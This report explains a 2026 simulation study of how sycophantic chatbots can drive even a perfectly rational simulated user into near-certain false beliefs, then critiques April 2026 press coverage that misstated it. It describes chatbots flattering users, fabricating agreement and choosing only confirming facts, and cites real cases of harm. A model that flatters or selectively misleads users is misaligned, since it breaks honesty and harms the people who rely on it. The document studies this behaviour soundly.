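# How the press reported the 2026 MIT and University of Washington paper on sycophantic chatbots and delusional spirals

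## The simulation that the press reported on

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with what its user says, whether or not it is true. In 2025 newspapers described people who had come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of plainly false claims, and many commentators blamed sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether sycophancy could do this even to someone who reasons perfectly, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The four authors, from MIT and the University of Washington, posted the paper as a preprint, before peer review, on 22 February 2026. The press covered it in April 2026 and again in August, and some of the coverage presented it as a proof about ChatGPT.

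The paper describes a computer simulation used to study the link between flattery and delusion. The researchers wrote a small program in which an imaginary user and an imaginary bot exchange messages about a yes-or-no question, ran it many thousands of times, and counted how often the user became almost certain of the wrong answer. They used no human subjects and tested no commercial chatbot. The imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she updates her beliefs on new evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Economists and cognitive scientists have long used such reasoners to study echo chambers and political polarization. If a flawless reasoner can go wrong in a given setting, faulty reasoning is not needed to explain why people go wrong there.

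Chatbots become sycophantic partly through training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model toward the replies that people rate highly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people are more likely to prefer a reply that matches their own views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies this explanation. It found that in three collections of such ratings, the preference for validating replies was modest on average and often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

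### One round of conversation

The authors illustrate the yes-or-no question by asking whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In every simulation the true answer is "safe", but neither the user nor the bot knows it.

A round begins when the user states an opinion, without saying how confident she is. The program draws her opinion at random in proportion to her current belief, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous has a 70% chance of saying so and a 30% chance of saying the opposite. The bot then privately samples two data points, which the authors compare to the day's headlines. One might be a study that either finds or fails to find a link between vaccines and autism. The other might be a report of a child who had either a sore arm or a severe allergic reaction after a flu shot. The bot picks one of the two and tells the user about it. She updates her belief and carries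 it into the next round.

The bot picks each reply in one of two ways. An impartial reply truthfully reports a data point chosen at random, while a sycophantic reply is the one that will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic, so the bot is always impartial at π = 0 and always sycophantic at π = 1. If the user says "dangerous" in one round and "safe" in the next, a sycophantic bot will back her both times, because it does not aim to convince her of anything in particular.

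In the simulation, a delusional spiral is the user's growing confidence in the false belief over the conversation. The authors call a spiral catastrophic if the user reaches 99% confidence at any point. This threshold represents the level at which a person might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. All the rates they report are for catastrophic spirals.

The user starts at 50% confidence. Each data point favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the false belief with probability 2/5. A conversation lasts 100 rounds. The researchers varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each step. They chose these values arbitrarily from a range that seemed plausible, and report that other choices change the overall rates but not the pattern between conditions.

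### How a perfect reasoner gets to 99%

The naive user believes the bot is impartial, so she treats every reply as an unbiased sample of the evidence. A headline against vaccines is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (3/5) as if they are safe (2/5). Under Bayes' rule, she must therefore multiply her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 whenever she hears such a headline, and divide them by 1.5 whenever she hears one in favour of vaccines.

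She begins at even odds. One reply against vaccines raises her confidence in the false belief to 60%, and three raise it to 77%. Eleven raise it to 98.9%, just short of the threshold, and a twelfth raises it to 99.2%, or odds of about 130 to 1. The order of the replies makes no difference. She reaches the threshold if replies for the false belief outnumber replies for the true one by 12 at any point within 100 rounds.

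The even starting odds matter a good deal. A user who gave the false belief only a 1% chance would need a surplus of 23, and at first she would voice that belief only about once in a hundred rounds, so a sycophantic bot would have little to agree with. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of catastrophic spirals. Their settings suit a question on which someone is torn better than they suit the conviction of having made a fundamental mathematical discovery, one of the real delusions the paper cites.

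Whether the surplus builds up depends on the kind of reply. Four kinds occur in the simulations, and the settings fix how often each of them favours the false belief:

| Kind of reply | After the user voices the false belief | After the user voices the true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, free to fabricate | 100% | 0% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% |
| Random fabrication | 50% | 50% |

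The 64% comes from the bot having two data points to choose from. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth, so both do in 9 rounds out of 25, or 36%. In the remaining 64%, at least one data point is true but misleading, and a sycophantic bot can use it. An impartial bot would have reported a misleading data point only 40% of the time.

### The naive user

Under the paper's settings, the naive user spirals less than 0.8% of the time with an impartial bot. The rate is not quite zero because an honest source can produce an unlucky run of evidence.

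With a sycophantic bot that may fabricate, which the authors call a hallucinating bot, the rate of catastrophic spirals rises with π and reaches one half at π = 1. The rate is already above the impartial baseline by a statistically significant margin at π = 0.1, but with 10,000 conversations at each step, even a small difference is enough to rule out chance. The settings imply a rate of about 3% at most at π = 0.1, which is several times the baseline.

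The figure of one half applies to a bot that always echoes the user's opinions, so the conversation contains no information about vaccines. The user counts the echoes as evidence and ends up certain of one answer or the other. She settles on the false answer half the time because the set-up is symmetrical, and users who become certain of the truth have no better grounds for it. The authors attribute the outcome to the opinion that the user voices first. But the first reply raises her confidence in that opinion to only 60%, so she may still voice the opposite one in the second round, and the outcome depends on the first few rounds together.

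Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, independently rebuilt the model at Tel Aviv University, with 50 rounds instead of 100, and got nearly the same curve. The naive user was deluded in 44.5% of runs at π = 0.8 and in 50.6% at π = 1. The published result is therefore unlikely to come from a programming error, though rerunning the same equations cannot show whether they describe real people.

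Fabrication alone could explain some of this harm, so the authors added a control bot that invents replies just as often but picks them at random, regardless of what the user has said. This bot also causes spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero. At π = 1 its replies amount to tosses of a fair coin, which gets 12 ahead on a chosen side within 100 tosses in about 23% of tries, while the sycophantic bot causes a spiral half the time. The difference comes from feedback. A random falsehood that nudges the user toward "dangerous" doesn't affect the next reply, but a nudge from the sycophantic bot makes her more likely to say "dangerous" again and have it confirmed again. This comparison is the authors' main reason for calling sycophancy a cause of spirals rather than something that merely accompanies false information. The causal claim applies within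 the model, where they could switch sycophancy on and off and hold everything else fixed.

The next condition keeps the naive user but forbids the bot to lie. This factual sycophant says only true things but picks the ones that best support the user's stated opinion. It is meant to represent chatbots that look up and cite sources but are still trained to please. The rate of delusional spirals is much lower than when the bot can lie, but it still rises with π and is significantly above baseline from π = 0.1, even though the user hears only true data over all 100 rounds. The paper shows the curve only as a chart, but a calculation from its settings puts the peak at about 15%.

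The table above shows why a truthful bot can do this. For a user who is still at 50%, the two figures for the factual sycophant average 40%, which makes it exactly as misleading as an impartial bot. The problem starts once chance has moved her some way toward the false belief. If the bot always flatters and she is more than about 71% sure of the false belief, she voices it so often that most of the true facts she hears support it. Hearing three more misleading replies than helpful ones is enough to take her past that point.

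### The informed user

The naive user reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial. An obvious remedy is to correct that assumption, for example through journalism or warning labels. The researchers had reason to doubt that this would be enough, because Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users in widely reported cases, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery and kept talking to them anyway. To find out whether wishful thinking was to blame, the researchers warned a simulated user who is incapable of it that the bot might not be impartial.

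The informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies. She does not know π, how often it flatters, so she starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply she revises her estimates about vaccines and the bot together. If the bot supports her both when she says "dangerous" and when she says "safe", she recognizes the flattery and begins to discount what it tells her.

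On average, her estimate of π tracks the true value. With a heavily sycophantic bot, she concludes that it is useless as a source and stays near 50%. With a mostly impartial one, she moves toward the truth. Catastrophic spirals still occur in some runs, however. With a bot free to fabricate, her rate of spirals is significantly above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and it falls from 0.6 onward because constant flattery is easy to spot. A bot that fabricates at random generally does her less harm than the sycophant, but it does more at π of 0.8 and above because random inventions leave no pattern for her to detect.

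All of these rates are tiny. The paper's charts for the informed user stop at 1.5%, while those for the naive user run to 60%. Probability theory nearly guarantees this gap. A reasoner who correctly understands her source can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible. If it happened more often, her 99% confidence would be too high. The naive user can exceed that limit only because she is wrong about the bot. The claim that even a perfectly rational user is vulnerable therefore covers two very different results. A rational user with a mistaken belief about the chatbot may be deluded half the time, while one who understands the chatbot is deluded about one time in a hundred or less, which is slightly more often than if it had been impartial.

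*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, the AI sends a single message that leans toward the user's existing view. A rational user who knows how strongly such systems lean on average discounts the message correctly on average, but when her particular AI leans harder than she expected, she mistakes the excess for evidence. The informed user in the Chandra paper is vulnerable in much the same way at moderate values of π, where she struggles to tell a fairly sycophantic bot from an honest one that happens to agree with her.

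The last condition combines both remedies, an informed user and a factual sycophant. Her rate of spiraling stays far below the naive user's, but it rises with π, significantly from π = 0.2. Here the factual bot does more harm than the fabricating one, the reverse of the result for the naive user. The researchers suspect that selected truths are harder to recognize as flattery than inventions are. The table supports this to some extent, because the fabricating bot always agrees with the user, while the factual one sometimes has no agreeable fact to offer and contradicts her, much as an impartial bot would.

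Konigsberg also ran the informed user against the fabricating bot, and the user's rate of delusion stayed below 0.2% at every value of π. With between 800 and 1,500 conversations per setting, the rerun was too small to confirm or refute the slight rise reported in the original paper. It did show a harm that the 99% threshold misses. When the simulated user goes on to talk to a third person who trusts her, an informed user pulls that person away from the truth 85 to 95% as much as a naive user does. Much of that effect probably comes from missing knowledge rather than false belief, because an informed user who has talked to a constant flatterer is still near 50% and has little of the truth to pass on. Still, a low rate of catastrophic spirals does not mean that users end up well informed.

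### How sycophantic real chatbots are

Applying the curves to actual products requires an estimate of π for those products. Chandra and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50 to 70%, which they credit to *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025). On the naive user's curve, a value in that range would imply that delusion is common, but the estimate does not fit the model well.

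In *SycEval*, researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro, all since replaced by newer models, mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers and recorded whether the models changed them. Any change in correctness counted as sycophancy, even from a wrong answer to a right one, as *FIGS* (2026) explains in a comparison of such tests. The overall rate was 58.19%, of which changes from wrong to right made up 43.52 points. Changes from right to wrong came to 14.7%, a figure that Batista and Griffiths (2026) quote separately in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. None of these numbers measures π, the probability that a chatbot in the middle of a long conversation will choose whatever best supports the user's last remark. The value of π for any real chatbot is unknown and probably varies with the topic and the user.

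### What the authors conclude, and for whom

The authors make three recommendations for developers and policymakers. They advise against treating delusional spirals as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking, since an ideal reasoner is vulnerable too. They argue that developers should tackle sycophancy directly because reducing fabrication is not enough. They also expect awareness campaigns to lower the rate of spirals without eliminating the problem. On the small rates that remain after fabrication is reduced and users are warned, they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." The simulation's rates can't be used in this calculation, because they depend on settings that the authors chose arbitrarily.

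The authors' one argument for extending the result from the simulated user to real people is that humans can't be expected to be more robust than an ideal Bayesian, so if she is vulnerable, nobody should be surprised that they are too. This is persuasive for the informed user, who makes the best possible use of what she hears, but weaker for the naive user, who is designed to trust the bot. Someone who ignores chatbots reasons worse than the naive user but is safe from them. Real users can also ask a friend or look something up elsewhere, while the simulated user has no source but the bot. Other differences make real people more vulnerable, since some of them, as the authors note from earlier studies, recognize flattery and welcome it.

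The authors limit the paper to how sycophancy affects belief and leave out other things that reports of "AI psychosis" describe, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from friends. The simulated bot is also much simpler than a language model. It has no memory, tone or powers of persuasion, and can only report one of two facts.

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar theory on 557 real people: that a rational user mistakes examples selected to fit her guess for independent evidence. Each participant had three rounds with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. Among those who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, against 5.9% of those who used the unmodified chatbot, which raised people's confidence about as much as a version instructed to be sycophantic. The result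 supports the mechanism in a game that took about five minutes and had nothing at stake. It is weaker evidence about the effect of praise, because 11.8% of participants found the rule with a version told to make them feel intelligent, more than with the unmodified chatbot.

Evidence from actual spirals comes from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, a kind of flattery that the simulation doesn't include. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a statistical model to conversations of this kind. The fit is clearly better when the model includes the effect of the chatbot's delusional messages on the user's later ones, as well as the user's effect on the chatbot. The simulation has the same feedback loop. Because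 the logs come only from people who reported harm, they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would be harmed.

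## How the paper was reported in April 2026

No known press report of the simulation paper by Chandra and colleagues predates 1 April 2026, more than five weeks after they posted it, but the subject was already in the news. On 20 March, the technology site Futurism published *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), about an analysis of real conversations, in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. On 26 March, *Science* published a Stanford-led study of chatbot sycophancy by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues (the Cheng study), which several outlets soon reported together with the simulation. The earliest datable attention to the simulation was on the social network X.

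### Two threads on X

Two threads about the paper circulated on X around 1 April, one by a user named Nav Toor and the other by God of Prompt, an account that shares techniques for prompting chatbots. The fullest record of both is a pair of summaries on Blockchain.News, a site that covers cryptocurrency and AI. The summaries read as if a machine wrote them, and each covers its thread in the opening paragraph, then turns to general business forecasts. They are reasonable evidence of what the threads claimed, but not of the threads' exact wording.

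Blockchain.News' *AI Chatbots and Delusional Spirals* (2026) is time-stamped 5:46 a.m. on 1 April. It summarizes a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who had shared Toor's thread and objected to it. People were already sharing the thread widely by then, so Toor must have posted it earlier, possibly on 31 March.

Toor presented the paper as a mathematical proof that ChatGPT causes delusional spirals, and apparently that it does so by design. According to the thread, the researchers had tested the industry's two fixes, making chatbots truthful and warning users about flattery, and both had failed because of the way companies train chatbots on human feedback. In the simulation, however, both fixes help a great deal. A truthful bot cuts the naive user's worst rate of spirals from one half to about 15%, and a warning cuts it to under 1.5%. The authors attribute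 real chatbots' flattery to training on human feedback, but the simulation doesn't include that training, and its bot follows a fixed rule.

Toor's thread also contained two details that are not in the paper, which makes it possible to trace the thread's influence. One was that a man who came away from ChatGPT with grandiose beliefs had talked to it for 300 hours. The other was that a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had hospitalized 12 patients with psychosis linked to chatbots. The paper names the man, Allan Brooks, and cites the *New York Times* story that the 300-hour figure comes from. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of that story in the Indian newspaper DT Next, describes Brooks as a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days. A writer who mentioned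 the 300 hours in an article on the paper must have had a second source, and in the first days of April Toor's thread was an obvious one.

Blockchain.News' *MIT Bayesian Model Finds Sycophantic Chatbots Can Amplify False Beliefs* (2026), published at 4:54 p.m. the same day, summarizes the God of Prompt thread. The thread's writer had read either the paper or a detailed account of it, and gave the 10,000 conversations per condition and the paper's figures for real cases: nearly 300 episodes, at least 14 deaths and 5 wrongful death lawsuits. The writer also correctly reported that the rate of spirals stays above the baseline after both fixes, which is more careful than Toor's statement.

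The researchers' simulation used no trained chatbots, and they gave 50 to 70% as a rough estimate of how often real products agree with users. The thread wrongly said they had run dialogues with chatbots that were trained on human feedback and agreed with users at that rate. Presenting the estimate as part of the simulation made the result look like a measurement of products already on sale.

God of Prompt also described the mechanism as Bayesian persuasion, an idea from economics. In the standard example, a prosecutor gets a judge to convict more often by choosing how to investigate a case, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Chandra and colleagues call their result for the informed user analogous, since she knows the bot's strategy and is still slightly more likely to reach a false conclusion. But the prosecutor wants a conviction, while the simulated bot supports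 whatever the user said last, so simply calling the bot a persuader makes it sound as though it has a position of its own.

### The first news items

The paper's abstract states that the effect "persists" under both remedies but gives no rates. Only the charts show how little of it persists when the user is informed, so anyone working from the abstract alone could easily overstate the result.

IBTimes UK's *Can AI Chatbots Make You Delusional?*, from the first days of April, follows the abstract almost sentence by sentence. It reports that the researchers modelled a very logical person, defined sycophancy within the model, found that even this person was vulnerable and that sycophancy played "a causal role" (the abstract's phrase), and tried two remedies. It says the problem "still happened a lot" under both remedies, though for the informed user it happened in fewer than 15 conversations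 in 1,000. The article explains well how a chatbot can mislead with true facts, which the abstract leaves out, and makes clear that the logical person was a model. However, it names no university, author or title, so a reader who wanted to check the claims would have had to search for the paper.

ProPakistani's *Researchers Warn AI Chatbots May Encourage 'Delusional Spiraling'*, from 1 April, gives none of the paper's results. The Pakistani news site reports that researchers from MIT have "raised concerns" and that experts are looking at solutions. It never mentions a simulation, so its readers would probably assume that the researchers had observed people using real chatbots. Its outline resembles Toor's: both mention training on human feedback, name OpenAI, and describe two fixes and doubts about both. Everything except the emphasis on OpenAI's chatbots could also have come from the paper,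 and ProPakistani doesn't mention the 300 hours or use the word "proof", so the resemblance isn't enough to show where the item came from.

ProPakistani adds a qualification that the authors don't make, which is that the two fixes may not be enough if people rely heavily on chatbots "without external verification". This describes the simulated user exactly, because the bot is her only source of information.

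The cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto gave the plainest statement of the method on the evening of 2 April. Shahid (2026), in *New MIT Study Warns AI Chatbots Can Make Users Delusional*, opens with "AI chatbots like ChatGPT" but soon adds, "The study did not test real users." Shahid then briefly describes the simulation, using the example of someone who asks about a health worry and receives only the facts that support it, a fair stand-in for the vaccine question in the paper. Shahid also reports that reducing false information helped but did not stop the problem. The weakness, again, is that the warned user is described as "still affected" with no indication of how rarely. None of Toor's telltale details appear, and the article is accurate enough to suggest that Shahid used the paper or a good summary of it.

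*Asia Business Daily*, the English-language service of the South Korean newspaper *Asia Economy*, covered the paper in more detail than any other outlet in those two days. Its article *AI Flattery Can Lead Even Rational Individuals Into Delusions*, also from 2 April, describes the scale of sycophancy from 0 to 1, the truthful and deceptive versions of the bot, and how the informed user tries to work out how much the bot flatters. It also reports that the informed user is most at risk when the flattery is subtle. That finding is in neither the abstract nor the recorded versions of the threads, so someone at the newspaper must have read the results.

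The same article correctly introduces the simulated user as an agent in a simulation, but then describes the agents as if they were people. It calls them "test subjects" and "participants", and reports that they could suffer "mental distress". The paper uses "catastrophic" to mean only that the user's confidence in the false belief has reached 99%. The article changes this to a "destructive" spiral, in which growing paranoia leads people to harm themselves and those around them.

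The newspaper's most serious error is its claim that people who know more about AI's risks are more vulnerable to flattery based on facts. The claim appears in the subheading, and the text repeats it about the test subjects. In the simulation, an informed user talking to a truthful flatterer spirals far less often than a naive one. The truthful flatterer is, however, more dangerous to an informed user than a fabricating one is. The newspaper mistook this comparison between two bots for a comparison between two users, and a reader who believed it might conclude that warnings about chatbots do harm.

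*Asia Business Daily* also quotes the researchers as saying that fact-based flattery is better at "breaching the user's logical defenses and implanting delusions". The paper contains no such sentence. Its closest remark is that the factual bot is "even more effective than the hallucinating bots" against an informed user. The quotation may be a Korean paraphrase that became direct speech in the English translation.

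Toor's version of the story is easier to recognize in two other items from 2 April. One is a 56-word brief from the Indian news app Inshorts, *MIT researchers prove AI chatbots like ChatGPT can send users in a 'delusional spiral'*. It includes the claim of proof and the man with the 300 hours, but doesn't explain how the researchers reached their result. It also wrongly places the man, Brooks, in the United States, when he lived near Toronto, and adds Gemini and Grok to the list of chatbots, though neither appears in the paper.

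The other is a newsletter, The AI Corner. Dominguez (2026), in *MIT Proved ChatGPT Is Designed to Make You Delusional*, combines the proof, the design, the failure of every fix and the 300 hours, much as Toor had done the day before. The newsletter reproduces the paper's first page and gives its title and date correctly, so Dominguez had at least looked at it. But Dominguez credits the work to "MIT and Berkeley", just above a caption that names the University of Washington, and writes that the perfectly rational person ended up delusional "every time the model ran", when this happened in at most half of the simulated conversations.

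A diagram in the newsletter shows a loop in which the user rates an agreeable answer highly and the chatbot learns that agreement brings a reward. This is roughly how companies train chatbots, but Chandra and colleagues studied a loop within a single conversation, between the user's opinions and the chatbot's replies. Better training might make a chatbot less sycophantic, but that loop can still operate as long as some sycophancy remains. Dominguez also offers paying subscribers nine prompts for getting honest answers, despite the headline that nothing being done about the problem will work.

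By the following weekend, outlets appeared to be drawing on one another's reports. Gujarat Samachar's *Overreliance on AI chatbots may weaken critical thinking, warn MIT researchers* (2026), from 4 April, states that researchers "reportedly" gave this warning, which suggests that the Indian newspaper got it from another report. Critical thinking is an odd theme for this paper, since the simulated user reasons as well at the end of the conversation as at the start, and the paper's first recommendation is not to attribute spirals to lazy thinking. Asianet Newsable reported the simulation together with the Cheng study. On 7 April, Inshorts' *Study finds ChatGPT and AI chatbots are changing the way we think* (2026) condensed Asianet's article and presented the two studies as a single joint study.

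The story also reached a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its entry for 5 April, *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026), comes with an explanation that describes delusional spiraling as a psychological harm to which the use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had "directly led". The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official view. Still, within days of the first press reports, the monitor had an entry based partly on a simulation without human subjects.

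### What the outlets told readers about the paper

Two longer articles from the first round interpreted the paper more than the quick items did. The Decoder, a German site that specializes in AI, published *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. Blaze Media, a conservative American company, published *A new study reveals why chatbots can drive even smart, sane people crazy* (2026), an essay by the novelist Andrew Edwards. The table lists both articles with the items of 1 and 2 April.

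| Date | Outlet | Headline | Tells readers the users were simulated | Gives the paper's title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | ProPakistani | Researchers Warn AI Chatbots May Encourage 'Delusional Spiraling' | No | No |
| Early April | IBTimes UK | Can AI Chatbots Make You Delusional? New Study Says Yes — Even for Rational Users | Yes, as "a model" | No |
| 2 April | Shahid, BeInCrypto | New MIT Study Warns AI Chatbots Can Make Users Delusional | Yes | No |
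| 2 April | Asia Business Daily | AI Flattery Can Lead Even Rational Individuals Into Delusions | Yes, but calls them "test subjects" | Yes |
| 2 April | Inshorts | MIT researchers prove AI chatbots like ChatGPT can send users in a 'delusional spiral' | No | No |
| 2 April | Dominguez, The AI Corner | MIT Proved ChatGPT Is Designed to Make You Delusional | Only by mentioning "the model" | Yes |
| April | The Decoder | Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove | Yes | No |
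| April | Blaze Media | A new study reveals why chatbots can drive even smart, sane people crazy | No | Yes |

Only The Decoder and Dominguez name the University of Washington, where the second author, Max Kleiman-Weiner, works. IBTimes UK names no institution, and the others name only MIT or one of its departments. Dominguez gives the preprint's reference number, and The Decoder says that the researchers' model is available online.

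None of the eight outlets quotes an interview with an author or an outside expert's comment on the paper. The only independent scientist quoted is the neuroscientist Michael Halassa, in Edwards's essay, and he was writing the year before about chatbots in general. Mollick's objection was public by the morning of 1 April, but none of the eight mentions it. Readers therefore had only the judgment of the outlets' writers or the paper's authors on how much a simulation of this kind could show.

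### The Decoder

The Decoder gives the fullest account of the method. It lists the documented cases and deaths the authors cite and tells the story of Eugene Torres, the accountant whose chatbot convinced him that he was living in a false universe. It then explains a round of the simulated conversation step by step and defines the sycophancy rate correctly.

It reports two results in figures, both for the naive user with a bot that can fabricate. At a sycophancy rate of 10%, catastrophic spirals are "significantly more common" than with an impartial bot. At 100%, half of the simulated users end up more than 99% sure of something false. The first result is easy to misread because "significantly" is a statistical term here, and the rate of catastrophic spirals at 10% sycophancy is about 3% at most.

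The Decoder makes a small mistake when it adds, directly after the figure for constant flattery, that some users quickly learned the truth. The paper includes a similar remark, but about a bot that flatters in 80% of its replies and is honest in the rest. When a bot flatters every time, users who end up believing the truth haven't learned it, because they have only heard their own opinions repeated.

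Of the eight outlets, only The Decoder showed readers how small the informed user's risk is, by reproducing the paper's four charts of how often spirals occur. The two charts for the informed user have a much finer vertical scale than the two for the naive user, so their curves look about as steep at first glance, but The Decoder's caption states that the informed user's values are much lower overall. The article accurately reports that both remedies reduce the risk significantly without eliminating it, but does not indicate by how much.

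Some of the article's terms are looser than its explanation. It calls the factual sycophant a "fact-checking bot", which suggests a program that corrects the user's mistakes. The simulated bot picks the true fact that pleases the user most, and never corrects anyone. The article's "educated users" are also a special case, because the simulated informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, which no warning label could teach a real person.

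The Decoder leaves out the paper's estimate that real chatbots flatter 50 to 70% of the time, and writes only that nearly all chatbots are sycophantic to some degree, depending on the model and the conversation. This was a good decision because the estimate fits the paper's model poorly. A more serious omission is an explanation of the control bot that fabricates at random, which appears only as a dashed line in the charts. That bot provides the paper's main evidence that sycophancy causes spirals, so readers have to take the causal claim on trust. The Decoder also doesn't mention that the paper is a preprint.

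The Decoder's article goes slightly further than the authors on what the simulation means for real people, then qualifies its claim. It describes the ideal user as an upper limit on human robustness and concludes that real people "should be expected to fare worse", while the authors write only that nobody should be surprised if humans are vulnerable too. The article cites the Cheng study as support from real people and ends with what it calls the biggest caveat: the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question, real users are likely to behave very differently, and how often such spirals happen with today's chatbots is an open question. None of the other seven outlets states the paper's limits so clearly. But the caveat comes in the last paragraph, and many people read only the headline, which says the researchers "formally prove" their result.

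### Blaze Media

Edwards's essay in Blaze Media uses the paper as evidence in an argument about who controls the truth. Edwards begins by claiming that AI engineers keep tinkering with the "balance of truth", a phrase that is in quotation marks in the essay but doesn't come from the paper. Edwards writes that these engineers want outcomes that fit their worldview, which is largely secular and aims at a global, post-traditional economy with a hollow kind of spirituality. According to Edwards, they also expect everyone else to accept that only they are qualified to be in charge. The essay's comparison of chatbots to a hall of mirrors is part of the same argument.

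Edwards quotes the abstract accurately but describes the experiment loosely. Edwards writes that the researchers took two approaches, testing an ideally rational "human interlocutor" and warning the human user that the chatbot was sycophantic. Neither case involved a human. The ideal reasoner is the user in every condition, and the researchers tried two remedies on her, the warning and a bot restricted to true facts. Edwards omits the truthful bot, although it is in the next passage quoted from the abstract.

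The essay's central claim, that chatbots can do harm by telling people too much truth, nevertheless seems to come from the truthful bot. Edwards writes that "too much truth" sends users into a "psycho-sphere" where they research red heifers, Jekyll Island and the moon landing, while too little restricts innovation and curiosity. On this view, the engineers are looking for an amount of truth that keeps people both engaged and manageable.

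The simulation suggests the opposite. In each round the truthful bot has two true facts and reports only the one that suits the user, so the harm comes from withholding the other. If it reported both, even the naive user would receive a fair sample of the evidence, and her risk of a catastrophic spiral would be no higher than with an impartial bot. The paper doesn't address the second half of Edwards's claim, since nothing in the simulation represents curiosity or innovation.

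The paper doesn't support the charge of steering either. Chandra and colleagues state that their bot has no goal of convincing the user of anything. A chatbot that always agrees would confirm a religious user's beliefs as readily as a secular user's, so it would be a poor tool for spreading a particular worldview. Edwards may still be right to worry about how much influence a few companies have over what people read, but the paper contains no evidence about those companies.

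Edwards blames "recursion", which the essay explains as the process by which machines improve themselves. The simulated bot doesn't improve or change. The authors use the word "recursively" for the informed user's reasoning about how a flattering bot would choose its replies to someone who trusted it, which helps protect her. Edwards also concludes that engineering chatbots away from truth "appears to cause genuine psychosis", but the authors put "AI psychosis" in quotation marks and measured only the user's confidence in one false statement.

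The essay closes with two men who discussed mathematics with chatbots. One is the man with the 300 hours, whose story Edwards takes from the *New York Times* and describes as a case from before "scientific confirmation", as if the simulation had since confirmed it. The other is Denis Tremblay, a French user of X who discussed original mathematical ideas with several chatbots while keeping what Edwards calls "critical distance", and who came to no harm. His case alone can't show that critical distance protected him. Edwards could have supported the point better with the simulation, in which a user who knows that the bot may flatter her, and allows for it, almost never spirals.

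## How a simulation came to be called a proof about ChatGPT

In their abstract, Chandra and colleagues limit their main claim to their model, in which even a perfectly rational user can fall into a delusional spiral. Within six weeks, Nav Toor's thread on X and Dominguez's newsletter had turned this into a proof that ChatGPT is designed to make people delusional and that no remedy works. The claim had changed in several ways, some easier to defend than others.

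### "Prove"

There is a reasonable case for the word "prove". The researchers defined the user, the bot and the conversation so exactly that some results can be deduced without a simulation. One is that a naive user whose bot always flatters and can fabricate becomes certain of the wrong answer half the time. Nearly every such conversation leaves the user certain of one answer or the other, and the set-up is symmetric, so both answers are equally likely.

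It is easy to prove that a perfectly rational user can spiral, but this is a weak claim because even an honest bot can cause a spiral by bad luck. Twelve misleading facts in a row are enough to take the naive user past 99% confidence in a false claim, and under the paper's settings about one conversation in 60,000 begins that way. The more interesting claim, that flattery makes spirals more frequent, rests on counts of simulated conversations. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for the observed rates and states no theorem.

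The authors' own vocabulary may have encouraged the word "proof". They call their work a "formal computational model", where "formal" means stated in exact mathematical terms. The Decoder wrote that they "formally prove" their result, and *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University blog post, describes the paper as a "formal mathematical proof". A mathematician could calculate all the naive user's rates exactly, because her belief depends only on how many more replies she has heard for one answer than for the other. But even a real theorem wouldn't justify the headlines about ChatGPT, because it would still be about an imaginary user and an imaginary bot.

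Web Directions' essay *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* describes the same habit of dropping a model's assumptions in coverage of three other papers. In one of those papers, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved in 2024 that language models must hallucinate, but they counted any failure to reproduce the output of a computable function as a hallucination. The essay points out that a pocket calculator also hallucinates by that definition.

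An article that uses the word "prove" isn't necessarily careless, though. The newsletter Ninzaverse says the study "mathematically proves" that conversational AI can encourage even logical people to become delusional, but it also says that the researchers didn't experiment on ChatGPT users and that nobody designed ChatGPT to delude people. ProPakistani didn't use the word "proof", but it didn't mention the simulation either, so its readers learned less about the study than Ninzaverse's did.

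### From possible to certain

UNU writes that the model proves the spiral is "structurally guaranteed, regardless of the user's initial skepticism". Dominguez writes that it happens to perfectly rational people "every single time". The highest rate of spiraling in the paper, however, is one half.

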